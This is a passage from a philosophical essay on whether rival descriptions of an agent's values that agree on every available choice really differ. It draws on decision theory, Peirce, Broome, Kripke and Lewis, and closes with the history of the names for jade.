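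It can also lead us to mistake a question that nobody can answer yet for one that has no answer. James borrows an example from the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who taught students to ask how the world would be different if one theory or the other were true. Chemists had long argued over whether substances called tautomers had an unstable hydrogen atom that moved back and forth inside the molecule, or were unstable mixtures of two compounds. Ostwald held that no experimental fact could possibly depend on the answer. He said the quarrel was as unreal as one over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise.

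Ostwald was right about the dough, but in 1911 Ludwig Knorr showed that he was wrong about the chemistry. Knorr used very low temperatures to isolate both forms of acetoacetic ester, the standard example of a tautomer, so there were two compounds to mix. Ostwald had treated the experiments chemists could do at the time as all the experiments there could be. We avoid this mistake if we apply the strict criterion carefully, because under it two translations are the same only relative to a stated option set. But we can easily drop that qualification and conclude that they are simply the same.

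James's wording also differs from the criterion in asking about a difference to *anyone*, in conduct "imposed on somebody, somehow, somewhere and somewhen". The agent in the corridor has no choice that depends on the value of square 5, but its owner might, for instance when deciding whether to unlock the door. By James's test, the difference between A and B is then real, even though the agent can do nothing about it.

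### Utility as a summary of choices

Economists arrived at something like the second premise by a different route. Their theory of demand assumed that shoppers maximize utility, but nobody could measure utility reliably. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead, an approach now called *revealed preference*. Suppose loaves cost £1.50 and a cheese costs £4. A shopper spends £10 on four loaves and a cheese, although six loaves would have cost only £9. This reveals a preference for the first basket. If the shopper later buys the six loaves when the first basket is still affordable, no fixed ranking without ties can fit both purchases. If their purchases never conflict in this way, directly or through a chain of other baskets, we can assign the baskets numbers that match the choices and call those numbers utilities.

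*Representation theorems* do the same for choices under uncertainty. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose method of measuring utility by odds came up earlier, began with an agent's preferences between lotteries and asked what would make them fit a utility function. Four conditions are enough:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if only to find them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
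- **Continuity:** if L is better than M and M is better than N, then some gamble between L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence:** if L is better than M, then a coin toss between L and some third lottery is better than a coin toss between M and that same lottery, and likewise for any other odds.

If an agent's preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers L to M exactly when L has the higher expected value of u.

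Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage showed that these too could be derived from choices. In his theory, an option is an *act*, which leads to some outcome in each possible state of the world. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than win the same prize if a fair coin lands heads is treating rain as more than 50 per cent likely. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences between acts obey his axioms chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, given a definite set of probabilities and a utility function.

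On the behaviourist reading of these results, an agent chooses as if it had a utility function, and there is no further fact about its utilities. We say that square 4 has high utility because the agent would choose it, so the utility doesn't explain the choice. The number is shorthand for a pattern of choices. The second premise is then true by definition, and it makes no sense to ask which of two functions an agent "really" has if both fit all its choices.

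The theorems are compatible with this reading but don't prove it. They show that certain preferences can be summarized by a number, which we would also expect if something in the agent's head produced them. So being able to measure how much an agent values something from its preferences doesn't show that valuing is only a fact about preferences.

These theorems also require preferences about more choices than any agent will ever make. Completeness requires the agent to have preferences between all lotteries over the outcomes in question. If square 5 is one of those outcomes, this includes lotteries with square 5 as a prize, whether or not the door is locked, and then A and B represent different preferences. If we left square 5 out, the theorem would give values only to the first four squares, where A and B are the same function. But the theorem doesn't determine which outcomes to include.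 Savage's theory even requires preferences between acts that no one could perform, because it combines outcomes and states of the world almost without restriction. The choices that utility summarizes in these theorems are mostly hypothetical, so the theorems fit Peirce's wide test better than his diamond example.

### The agent that believes only in atoms

The criterion is most convincing when no additional option could separate two descriptions of an agent. One example is Arbital's diamond maker, which can conceive only of universes made of classical atoms. We could describe this agent as believing only in universes with fundamental atoms, or as caring only about such universes. Arbital argues that the two descriptions are interchangeable because they lead to the same behaviour.

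The reason is that beliefs and values affect a choice only after the agent has multiplied them together. The expected utility of a plan a is the sum, over all possible universes w, of

P(w) × U(a, w),

where P(w) is the probability of the universe and U(a, w) is the utility of carrying out the plan in it. Let the *disbeliever* give every universe made of quarks a probability of zero. All those terms vanish, whatever utilities they contain. Let the *indifferent* agent give quark universes a total probability of q, which may be very close to 1, and value all of them at the same number k, whatever happens in them. It divides the rest of its probability among the atomic universes in the same proportions as the disbeliever. Then, for every plan,

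EU(indifferent) = q·k + (1 − q) · EU(disbeliever).

Since q and k don't depend on the plan, one expected utility is a rescaled version of the other, so the two agents rank all plans the same way.

Suppose plan X would make 100 diamonds in an atomic universe and none in one made of quarks, while plan Y would make 10 in the first and a million in the second. The disbeliever scores the plans at 100 and 10. An indifferent agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of quarks, and sets k at zero, scores them at 0.1 and 0.01. Both choose X and give up the million diamonds that Y would make if the universe were made of quarks.

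New evidence won't make the disbeliever and the indifferent agent choose differently unless q reaches exactly 1. It may change q, but it changes the proportions among the atomic universes in the same way for both. New abilities won't make them choose differently either, because the equation holds for any plan we add. Their agreement is much firmer than the agreement between A and B, which ends when somebody finds the key. Even the wide version of the criterion would count the disbeliever and the indifferent agent as the same.

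In Savage's theory, an event is *null* if the agent's preferences between acts never depend on what the acts would lead to in that event. The agent might disbelieve in the event or be indifferent to what happens in it, and its choices can't show which. Savage's axioms assume that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every event that isn't null, so an agent that doesn't care about quark universes is treated as not believing in them. This assumption is a convention for separating belief from value, and no choice by the agent could support or refute it.

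A programmer who wants to repair the agent may still need to know which description is correct. Suppose the disbeliever's code contains a utility function that counts diamonds in any kind of universe, and only its probabilities are wrong. Correcting them would make it start trying to make real diamonds. The same correction would do nothing for the indifferent agent, which already believes in quarks and needs new values. The pragmatist can fairly reply that this is a question about the code, which the programmer can settle by reading it, and that each repair creates a new agent with new choices. But the pragmatist then concedes that there was something to know about the old agent beyond its choices, though Arbital's claim still holds because it concerns only behaviour.

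A similar problem, which came up in the discussion of Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), can arise when the agent's own beliefs change. A believer might put avoiding God's displeasure above everything else and consider other harms only to break ties. These preferences violate continuity, since no gamble could make up for the slightest extra risk of displeasing God. Two actions hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so the believer acts almost exactly like someone who cares only about God's displeasure.

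Now suppose that both people stop believing in God. The first still has a complete set of values about suffering and now chooses by them alone, while the second has no values left. A pragmatist can point out that the two were never quite choice-equivalent, because an exact tie would have exposed the difference. That is true on the wide version of the criterion. But on the strict version, if an exact tie was never available to either of them, they had the same values until they lost their belief, even though only the first had any values left to translate afterwards.

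### The marble apple and pain

Dai's post is about why people don't seem to suffer from ontological crises as badly as machines might. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. It models the world as everyday objects, and its utility function takes a list of these as input. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The new model doesn't produce that list, so the robot crashes.

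People have also learned about particles, and they carry on as before. Dai thinks this is because we have never replaced our old ontology. We still model the world as people and things, and we use physics only where it improves our predictions. In that everyday model, pain is like a label attached to a person, and our values refer to that label, so we have never had to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Dai finds this "rather clever", but doubts that it will keep working if there are ever minds with unfamiliar structures, or people with vast numbers of copies.

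A pragmatist can take this as evidence for their view. People have gone centuries without a finished translation because hardly anything they did depended on one. One reader of the post remarked that learning that apples are made of atoms doesn't make them any harder to eat. Another reader asked for a moral problem that the lack of a translation was causing now. Someone offered the question of when a fetus can feel pain, and how many fetuses' suffering would equal a newborn's. The reader in effect applied the decision-relevance criterion, asking how many people had ever faced a situation where that calculation was relevant. But the person who raised the question had already named such a situation, in which someone who is pregnant may have to decide how much the fetus's point of view should count.

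The most direct objection to the criterion comes from another exchange under the post, about whether we can reduce everyday concepts to physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Mixed Reference* asks how a statement about apples on a table can be true when no particle in the universe carries any "appleness". It proposes conditions that sort physical states into those that contain apples on the table and those that don't. One participant asked what these conditions were, and whether an apple carved out of marble or an apple in virtual reality would satisfy them. The participant said that we can usually reply that it doesn't matter what we call the thing, but that we can't do this with something that appears, or seems to appear, as a term in our utility function, such as pain.

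The objection is strong because it seems to show that the pragmatist's favourite examples are badly chosen. Hardness, squirrels and dough belong to our description of the world. We can change how we use those words, adjust the rest of the description and still want all the same things, whereas changing what counts as pain changes what we want. A method that works for idle words might therefore be wrong for values.

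The pragmatist can accept the contrast and explain it. The apple question is idle because nobody's choice depends on it, whereas choices do depend on many questions about pain. When someone has to decide whether to give an animal an anaesthetic before an operation, two definitions of pain that differ on whether the animal would feel it lead to different actions, so the criterion already counts them as different. The apple question isn't always idle either. A customs officer who has to charge duty only on apples must decide whether to charge it on a crate of marble ones. "Apple" is here a term in a rule that somebody follows, as "going round" was when there was a dollar to be won.

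They can also deny that something matters just because it is a term in a utility function. A and B both contain a value for square 5, but the agent behind the locked door never uses it. Potential shaping can add terms to a reward function that cancel out over every path and affect no choice. So a word can appear in the formula for our values even if some disputes about its meaning are not disputes about what to do. The objection needs the stronger claim that a difference in what counts as pain matters even when no one could act on it.

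This defence leaves the hard part of the pain question open. We can use the criterion to show that we need a definition before we operate on the animal, but not to choose which definition to adopt. In the same discussion, the defender of reduction said that moral argument should settle such cases. The participant who had brought up the marble apple replied that whether it could do so was still an open problem. Pragmatists have no special answer to that problem and don't claim to have one.

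Those who accept the strict criterion must also accept an uncomfortable result about cases our choices can't affect. Suppose that two definitions of pain agree about every creature we could ever help or harm, and disagree only about creatures on a planet too distant for us to affect. By the strict criterion, the two definitions are different notations for the same values, and leaving out those creatures' pain is no more a mistake than calling the diamond in the cushion soft.

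## Can a preference be real if it could never be acted on?

Peirce would later have rejected the comparison with the diamond. He restated his doctrine in a series of three papers that began with *What Pragmatism Is* (1905). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce*, he now called it "pragmaticism" to distinguish it from the views of James and others. In the second paper, *Issues of Pragmaticism*, he changed his verdict on the diamond in the cotton. He now held that it had been hard all along, because it would have resisted scratching if anyone had tried.

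Peirce argues that a diamond's hardness is connected to its other properties. A diamond is crystallized carbon, and every diamond tested has combined the other properties of diamond with hardness. It would be very odd if one stone lacked hardness only because nobody happened to scratch it with another stone. Peirce also reread his own maxim. If the meaning of "hard" lies in what it would be sensible to do with a hard thing, then "it would resist if you pressed it" must be a statement that can be true even when nobody presses.

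Peirce gave up the strict version of the criterion and kept the wide one. Under the wide version, values A and B differ even while the door is locked, because they would lead to different choices if it were open.

### An agent that has never considered the case

The diamond's crystal structure makes the conditional true. An agent that has never considered square 5 may or may not have anything similar. We can compare three agents behind the locked door.

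One agent is like the diamond. It has a table in memory with a value for each of the five squares, and the last entry is 5. The agent has never looked up that entry, but if the door were open, its ordinary way of choosing would send it through.

Another agent has values for four squares and would work out the fifth only if it needed it. It would use a search like de Blanc's, which starts from a random point and doesn't always end at the same map. If the result depended on the starting point, it would be false that the agent would go through and also false that it would stay. At most, each would have a probability.

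The last agent would ask its owner what to do. It may be true that this agent would go through the door, but only because the owner would tell it to, so the conditional is mostly a fact about the owner. Philosophers have a related worry that testing a disposition can change it. Opening the door might teach the agent something that alters its values, and then its choice wouldn't show what they had been.

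People are probably like each of these agents at different times. Someone who has always loved diamonds but never heard of isotopes might accept a carbon-14 diamond if a jeweller called it a diamond, and refuse it if a physicist called it nuclear waste. It's hard to believe this person already had a preference.

A pragmatist can accept all of this. If the agent has a settled disposition, A and B describe different agents, and the wide criterion already counted them as different. If it has none, A and B are still different formulas, but the agent doesn't have one rather than the other. Peirce's revision therefore lets fewer unexercised preferences count as real than it seems to. It also excludes any preference that no choice could ever express, because there is then no conditional about choice that could be true.

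### Maurice and the mountains

The philosopher John Broome found preferences of that kind in an argument about rationality. A *Humean*, in the sense Broome takes from David Hume, believes that no single preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?*, first published in 1993, distinguishes extreme Humeans, who make no further claim, from moderate ones, who add that some *patterns* of preference are irrational. The usual example is a circle, in which someone prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

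*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out in detail Broome's example of Maurice, whose choices seem to form a circle. He chooses staying at home over going to Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home.

Maurice has an explanation. If he stays at home when he could have gone mountaineering, he looks like a coward, but nobody thinks him a coward for turning down Rome. He is therefore choosing among four outcomes and not three. Write Hr for staying at home after turning down Rome, and Hm for staying at home after turning down the mountains. His order is then

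Hr > Rome > mountaineering > Hm,

which isn't a circle at all.

This order implies that Maurice prefers Hr to mountaineering, but nobody can offer him that choice. If he could go mountaineering and stays at home instead, he has turned down the mountains, so he gets Hm. He can get Hr only when mountaineering isn't an option. For the same reason, nobody can offer him a choice between Hr and Hm. Broome calls preferences of this sort *nonpractical*. Someone who prefers square 5 needs only a key to act on that preference, but no increase in Maurice's abilities would let him act on a nonpractical one.

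Broome then asks what happens if we always allow this move. Every option would count as a different outcome depending on what it was up against. Maurice's three choices would then involve six outcomes (home against Rome, Rome against home, and so on), which make fifteen pairs. He can face only three of these pairs as choices, and no two of those three share an outcome. Transitivity, the rule against circles, applies only when preferences have outcomes in common, so it can't rule out any of his three choices. Nor could it rule out any other circle, including one due to simple confusion.

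We can make the rule constrain preferences again by requiring some nonpractical preferences to be neutral. If Maurice must be indifferent between Hr and Hm, between the two ways of going to Rome, and between the two ways of going mountaineering, then his preferences are circular again. But a Humean can't require this indifference, because that would mean calling a particular preference irrational. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

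The argument is awkward for anyone who thinks there is nothing more to preference than choice. If Maurice has no preferences beyond his possible choices, nothing distinguishes him from a muddled man who makes the same three choices without any thought of cowardice. James Dreier's reply to Broome in *Rational preference* (1996) depends on that distinction. As Mamou reports it, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home *because* of how the two compare. Maurice is rational if he does and also prefers Hr to mountaineering in imagination, but not if he simply hadn't noticed the circle in his preferences.

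Mamou doubts that this test works, and offers another imaginary traveller as a counterexample. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she loves skiing and doesn't worry about cowardice. She gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed in her own country. She seems reasonable, yet nothing suggests that she would prefer Hr to mountaineering. Mamou thinks that imaginary preferences can be evidence that a person is rational, but that we need a separate theory of which features of a choice matter to that person.

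Maurice and Mauricette would make the same choices among the three trips but seem to value different things. A pragmatist's best reply is to look for another choice on which they would differ, such as which pair of trips the friend will propose. Maurice would do best with home and Rome, because he could then stay at home without shame. Mauricette would do best with Rome and the mountains, because she could then go to Rome without giving up home. So their hidden preferences do affect something they can do.

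This reply is good, but it doesn't get rid of nonpractical preferences. Maurice might feel that avoiding the invitation was cowardly too. Staying at home after avoiding it would then be a new outcome, different from Hr. We can infer a preference for Hr from his choice of invitation only if we assume that how he got the invitation makes no difference to him, and no choice can test that assumption without creating another outcome of the same kind.

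### Evidence that isn't choice

Economists have debated a similar question for decades. *Behaviourists* treat a preference as a convenient description of what a person chooses, as in the revealed preference approach, while *mentalists* treat it as a state of mind that helps to cause the choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, for example, argued in 2012 that a preference is a total comparative evaluation, a judgement that compares options on everything the person considers relevant.

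Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mentalism against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued for what they called "mindless economics". Dietrich and List read Gul and Pesendorfer as holding that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, which is the pragmatist's second premise applied to economics.

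Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists have only pots, pans and other remains as evidence, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if choices were the only evidence we could ever have about preferences, theories of preference could still be about something other than choices. The evidence available to a science also tends to grow. Physicists knew the Higgs boson only from theory before they detected it.

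They also argue that preferences and beliefs are real because our best theories of economic decisions refer to them. In other sciences, we provisionally accept that the things our best theories refer to are real, unless we have a separate reason to doubt the theory. If economics is a normal science, we should do the same there.

This gives a reason to think the agent in the corridor has preferences, but not a reason to think it has A rather than B. Dietrich and List themselves accept that differences of scale between utility functions matter little, so mentalists also need a way to tell real differences from differences in notation.

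An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows how collecting more kinds of evidence could help distinguish between preferences that fit the same choices. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When there is no large apple, the guest takes the small one. The guest might be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in particular company. All of these explanations fit the choices, but they involve different mental processes and experiences, so a truthful guest would give a different account in each case if asked. The explanations may also predict different choices on other occasions.

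Only the reports and experiences go beyond the wide criterion. If politeness and approval-seeking would lead to different choices when nobody is watching, they were never choice-equivalent in the wide sense. We could add feelings about things that nobody can choose. Someone who wants to reach square 5 may hope that the door will open and be sorry when the key snaps in the lock, while someone with B's values has no reason for either feeling. People don't decide what to hope for, at least not in the way they decide where to walk, so hope and regret can be evidence of preferences when there is nothing to choose.

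A pragmatist can answer that speaking is an action. If the agent can tell us what it thinks of square 5, then it can do more than move around, and A and B may lead to different answers. But an agent that cares only about which square it stands in has no reason to answer truthfully, or at all. We can learn about its values from its answers only if it also values honesty or its builders have otherwise connected its speech to its utilities. The reply is weaker against hope and regret, because they aren't actions. A pragmatist would have to say that they show dispositions to act, such as trying the door handle from time to time, or that they have nothing to do with what the agent values, and both claims are hard to believe about someone mourning a friend.

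The best recent defence of behaviourism, Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), accepts that people have such states but argues that they aren't the preferences of decision theory. In her example, Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, though both are in the house each day. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee, but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm. These are attitudes to simple things like taste and calm. To describe her choices without contradiction, a decision theorist needs preferences between much more specific outcomes, such as drinking good coffee on a day with a meeting when there is plenty of milk left. Thoma doubts that people usually have attitudes to anything so specific. They weigh up their simpler attitudes and then just choose.

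Leaving out the mental causes also lets the theory apply more widely. People choose from habit, impulse or long thought, and researchers have successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. If preferences are only patterns of choice, one theory can cover all these cases.

If Thoma is right, the agent in the corridor may have no attitude to square 5 as such. It might want to be at the end of the corridor and also three steps from the left-hand wall. In the old corridor, both wishes led it to the same square. If we searched its mind for a preference between squares 4 and 5, we could find only those two wishes and nothing to settle which it would act on. Mental evidence would then show that A and B are both too definite.

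But Thoma's view doesn't support the strict criterion either. She counts hypothetical choices as well as actual ones, so A and B can describe different preferences even when the door is locked. In *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) she also accepts that we must consider an agent's beliefs to say which options it is choosing between. That is sensible, since an agent that hasn't noticed the key in square 2 doesn't show a dislike of square 5 by staying in square 4.

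A mentalist could say that a disposition to choose square 5, on coming to believe that it is within reach, is already a state of mind. Much of the dispute would then be about words. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, such as moving someone to act. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that claims about such states collapse into claims about dispositions, about which inputs would lead to which outputs. If so, functionalists can recognize a preference for square 5, but have no grounds for recognizing a preference that would make no difference to any output. Dietrich and List may be able to avoid this conclusion, because they hold only that playing the role is a sign of a mental state, and there may be more to the state than that.

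### Plus and quus

Dispositions may not be enough even when the agent has them. Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), with an example from arithmetic. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past you used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*. The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and otherwise it is 5. Every sum you had worked out before fits quus as well as plus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5. The sceptic asks what fact about you shows that you meant plus.

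Translation B is similar, since it differs from A only at the square the agent has never been able to enter. Armstrong's refactorings also work this way, because they match the old reward in every old case but can assign any reward in new ones.

The natural answer to the sceptic, which is Peirce's, is that you meant plus because you would have said 125 if someone had asked. Kripke has three objections. First, you have dispositions for only a limited range of sums, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die. Second, you are disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and nobody thinks you therefore mean a function with those mistakes built in. Third, what you meant is supposed to settle what you *should* say, and a disposition settles only what you *will* say.

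The second objection applies to an agent in the corridor that has A's table in its memory but a faulty circuit that would read the last entry as 3 instead of 5. If the door opened, the agent would stay in square 4. We could say it has B's values because of its dispositions, or that it has A's values because of its table and would stay by mistake. An engineer would probably say it has A's values, but that depends on knowing what the parts are for, which we can't learn from the agent's dispositions to choose.

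Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what you meant by a word. If that is right, there is no fact about whether an agent's values are A or B, but there is also no fact about whether anyone has ever meant addition by "plus". That result is too general for a pragmatist who wants to dismiss only differences that have no practical consequences.

David Lewis gave an influential reply in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He argued that some properties are more *natural* than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. When several interpretations fit someone's behaviour equally well, the correct one is the one that assigns more natural contents. Addition is more natural than quaddition, so a person who says "plus" means addition. Lewis applied the same idea to desires. We should interpret people as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a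 long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life that lasts an even number of weeks. The second interpretation might fit everything a person born on a Tuesday ever does, but on Lewis's view it would still be wrong.

If Lewis is right, two translations can differ even when they agree on every available action, and one can be the correct one. His reply also explains why we were right to ignore the refactorings with arbitrary exceptions. The reply also gives A an advantage over B, at least if nothing special about square 5 accounts for the drop in value.

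Appealing to naturalness helps much less with the rivals that cause trouble in practice. "Carbon with any number of neutrons" and "carbon with six neutrons" both pick out real kinds of thing, the first more useful to chemists and the second to nuclear physicists. "The last square" and "the fourth square from the left" are about equally simple. Ontological crises also raise a difficulty of their own, because what counts as a natural property depends on what the world is like, and the agent has just changed its mind about that. "Six protons" didn't appear in the old ontology, so the agent can't have considered it natural when it formed the value. Lewis would say that naturalness depends on how the world is and not on what the agent thinks, but then the agent may have valued something for years that it was unable to describe.

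### When beliefs and values change together

In every case so far, we could describe a choice that would distinguish the rival translations, or come close to distinguishing them. But Richard Jeffrey's decision theory allows rivals that no choice can distinguish.

Savage's theory keeps acts, states of the world and outcomes apart. Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), uses only propositions, which include statements about what the agent does. The agent prefers one proposition to another if it would rather the first were true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the possibilities in which it holds, weighted by how likely each of them is. An agent's preferences between all propositions then fix its probabilities and utilities less tightly than they do in Savage's theory. If P and U fit the preferences, so do P′ and U′, where

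P′(X) = P(X) · (c·U(X) + d)

U′(X) = (a·U(X) + b) / (c·U(X) + d).

The numbers a, b, c and d can take any values that meet three conditions: ad − bc is positive, c·U(X) + d is positive for every proposition X that has some chance of being true, and c·U(X) + d equals 1 when X is certain to be true, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. If c is zero, only the scale of U changes. Otherwise, the probabilities change as well.

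Take a farmer whose harvest may be good, ordinary or a failure. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1. The "even-handed" farmer has P and U, and the "hopeful" farmer has P′ and U′.

| Harvest | Even-handed: probability | Even-handed: utility | Hopeful: probability | Hopeful: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Good or ordinary | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Ordinary | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
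| Good or failed | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Ordinary or failed | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Failed | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

Both farmers put the six propositions in the same order, with a tie in the middle, though they seem to disagree about how likely the harvests are and how much they matter. The even-handed farmer thinks that a good harvest is no more likely than a failure, and that the step from failure to ordinary is worth as much as the step from ordinary to good. The hopeful farmer thinks that a good harvest is three times as likely as a failure, but that the step from failure to ordinary is worth three times as much as the step from ordinary to good, so the differences in belief and value cancel out.

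A coin toss can tell the two farmers apart only if we know what they think of the coin from something other than their preferences. Suppose we offer each farmer an ordinary harvest, or a toss that gives a good harvest on heads and a failure on tails. If both think the coin is fair, the even-handed farmer is indifferent, and the hopeful one, for whom the toss is worth −2/3, refuses it. But if the formulas also cover possibilities that involve the coin, the hopeful farmer gives heads a probability of 3/4. The toss is then worth ¾ · ⅔ − ¼ · 2 = 0, and both farmers are indifferent.

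New evidence doesn't distinguish the two farmers either. If both hear the same forecast and update their probabilities in the standard way, two formulas of the same form still connect them, with different values of c and d. New options don't distinguish them either, because an action is another proposition, and the formulas apply to it too.

There are ways to remove the freedom. If the utilities have no upper or lower limit, then c must be zero, because any other value would make some probability negative. The decision theorist James Joyce proposed adding a second ranking that records which propositions the agent thinks more likely. That works, but it requires the agent to have beliefs that its preferences don't determine, which a strict behaviourist would not accept.

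If probabilities and utilities are only a way of summarizing preferences, the farmers have nothing left to disagree about. Their two sets of numbers are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, with a more complicated conversion. If beliefs are also supposed to match the world, the farmers disagree about whether good harvests are more common than failures, and a record of past harvests could show that one of them is wrong. The second view seems much more plausible for people, who say what they expect and can be surprised.

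The difference would also matter to anyone who wanted to use a farmer's values without the farmer's beliefs. Suppose a manager takes over the farm, promises to follow the farmer's values, and has good evidence that the three harvests are equally likely. The manager would treat "good or failed" as no worse than "ordinary" when using the even-handed farmer's utilities, but as worse by 2/3 when using the hopeful farmer's, even though the two farmers would have agreed on every choice.

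An agent in an ontological crisis is in the manager's position, because it keeps its values but not its old beliefs. Its actions then depend on which utilities it carries over, although no choice under the old model could have shown which ones it had.

### Temporary and permanent agreement

Agreement between two translations is *temporary* if some possible addition to the available options would end it, and *permanent* if none would. A and B agree temporarily, because a key would be enough to make them disagree. A and "ten times A plus seven" agree permanently, as do the two farmers, as long as each keeps the beliefs that go with their values.

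Peirce's revision applies only to temporary agreement. It makes the difference between A and B real if the agent has a settled disposition about what to do if the door were open. It can't support a difference between the farmers, who would act alike whatever options they had. Thoma's hypothetical choices have the same limit. Broome's example bears on permanent agreement, because a menu that let Maurice choose between Hr and mountaineering would be contradictory, not just hard to arrange. The mentalists' other evidence can bear on both kinds of agreement. Hope can distinguish A from B before the door opens, and surprise can distinguish the farmers even though they will never choose differently. Lewis's preference for natural meanings also applies to both kinds, but it decides only between rivals that differ in naturalness.

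We should therefore be suspicious of an argument that moves from one kind to the other. We can reasonably say that nobody needs to choose between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it doesn't follow that nobody needs to choose between two definitions of diamond. The strict criterion treats these cases alike as long as the agent can't sort isotopes.

It can be hard to tell which kind of agreement we have. We can prove that a change of scale will never matter, and we can prove the same about the farmers under the conditions that Jeffrey's formulas require. We have no such proof for two definitions of pain that disagree only about creatures on a planet too distant for us to affect. Their agreement is permanent if our physics is right about what we can reach, but an agent in an ontological crisis has just learned that its picture of the world was wrong.

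## What has happened when old concepts met cases they had never had to sort?

Chinese carvers worked nephrite for thousands of years. They called it *yu*, which English speakers translate as "jade". Someone who wanted *yu* might have wanted that particular stone, or any stone that was as tough and beautiful and took as good a polish. They had little need to know which, because nephrite was the best stone they could buy either way. In the eighteenth century, traders began to bring in large amounts of a different stone that was also tough and beautiful.

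### Two stones called jade

Nephrite consists of short fibres matted together like felt. Barnes (2018) explains in *Understanding Chinese jade in a world context* that this makes it very difficult to break. Carvers can't easily chip it into shape, so they have to grind it with abrasives, and the time this takes helped to make it a mark of rank. Jadeite can look very similar, and carvers have to grind it too, but it is a different mineral, with sodium and aluminium where nephrite has calcium and magnesium. It is also denser, slightly harder and slightly less tough.

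People discovered jadeite in Burma in the thirteenth century, and a little of it reached China, but traders began importing it commercially only after 1784. *Broken Bangle* (Liu, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), a history of the names for jade, traces the trade to the Qianlong emperor, who became obsessed with jade after his wife died in 1748. He saw some bright green pieces and demanded to know where they came from. His armies repeatedly failed to conquer the mines, and the two sides eventually agreed that local traders would carry the stone down from the hills and sell it to Chinese merchants.

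In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), Joseph LaPorte uses the history of jade to argue that scientists often change a word's meaning when they study the samples it has been applied to. They find several kinds that the word could name, and because nothing in earlier usage picks out one of them, they have to choose. LaPorte was arguing against Hilary Putnam, who held that chemists had discovered what "water" meant all along. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. He argued that this liquid isn't water, because people on Earth had always used "water" for the stuff in their own lakes, which turned out to be H₂O.

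LaPorte uses jade as a real-life version of Putnam's Twin Earth. Levy summarizes the argument in a review that shares the title of LaPorte's book, *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*. Chinese craftsmen knew nephrite so well that they immediately recognized jadeite as a different material. If Putnam were right, they should have refused to call jadeite *yu*, but after a period of debate they extended the word to cover it. LaPorte thinks refusing would have been just as correct.

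With other gem names, people have sometimes gone by structure and sometimes by colour. "Topaz" originally meant a yellow stone, and when blue stones turned up with basically the same structure, people called those topaz too. But they kept "ruby" for red stones and left out stones of other colours with the same structure. Nothing about the stones made people choose structure for topaz and colour for ruby.

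Hacking (2007), in *The contingencies of ambiguity*, challenges this tidy history, partly by following the words through Europe. In the sixteenth century, the Spanish found people in Mesoamerica wearing a prized green stone. The Spanish thought it cured pains in the side and called it *piedra de ijada*, "stone of the flank", which became "jade". The Latin version, *lapis nephriticus* or "kidney stone", became "nephrite". But the Mesoamerican stone was jadeite, and Europeans went on to use both names for nephrite from Asia. Hughes, in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, draws on Hacking to explain how Europeans learned that the two stones differ. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour analysed bright green jade that soldiers had looted from the Summer Palace near Beijing, found that it was chemically different from the nephrite he had studied earlier, and named it jadeite.

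Europeans therefore started with jadeite and added nephrite without realizing it was a different stone, while the Chinese started with nephrite and added jadeite knowingly. Only the Chinese case resembles Twin Earth, and even there the decision may have been smaller than LaPorte suggests. Hughes notes that the Chinese gave the vivid green stone its own name, *feicui*, after the kingfisher's feathers. Liu and colleagues add that *yu* also covers agate, turquoise, lapis lazuli and many other stones. If the word was always that broad, carvers could apply it to jadeite without deciding anything. But it may once have been narrower. Barnes cites the geologist Wen Guang, who complained in 1989 that *yu* had originally meant only tremolite, a mineral found in nephrite, and had become so broad that it was meaningless. Levy objects separately that if the Chinese distinguish the two stones when it matters,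 calling both jade proves no more than calling koalas "bears".

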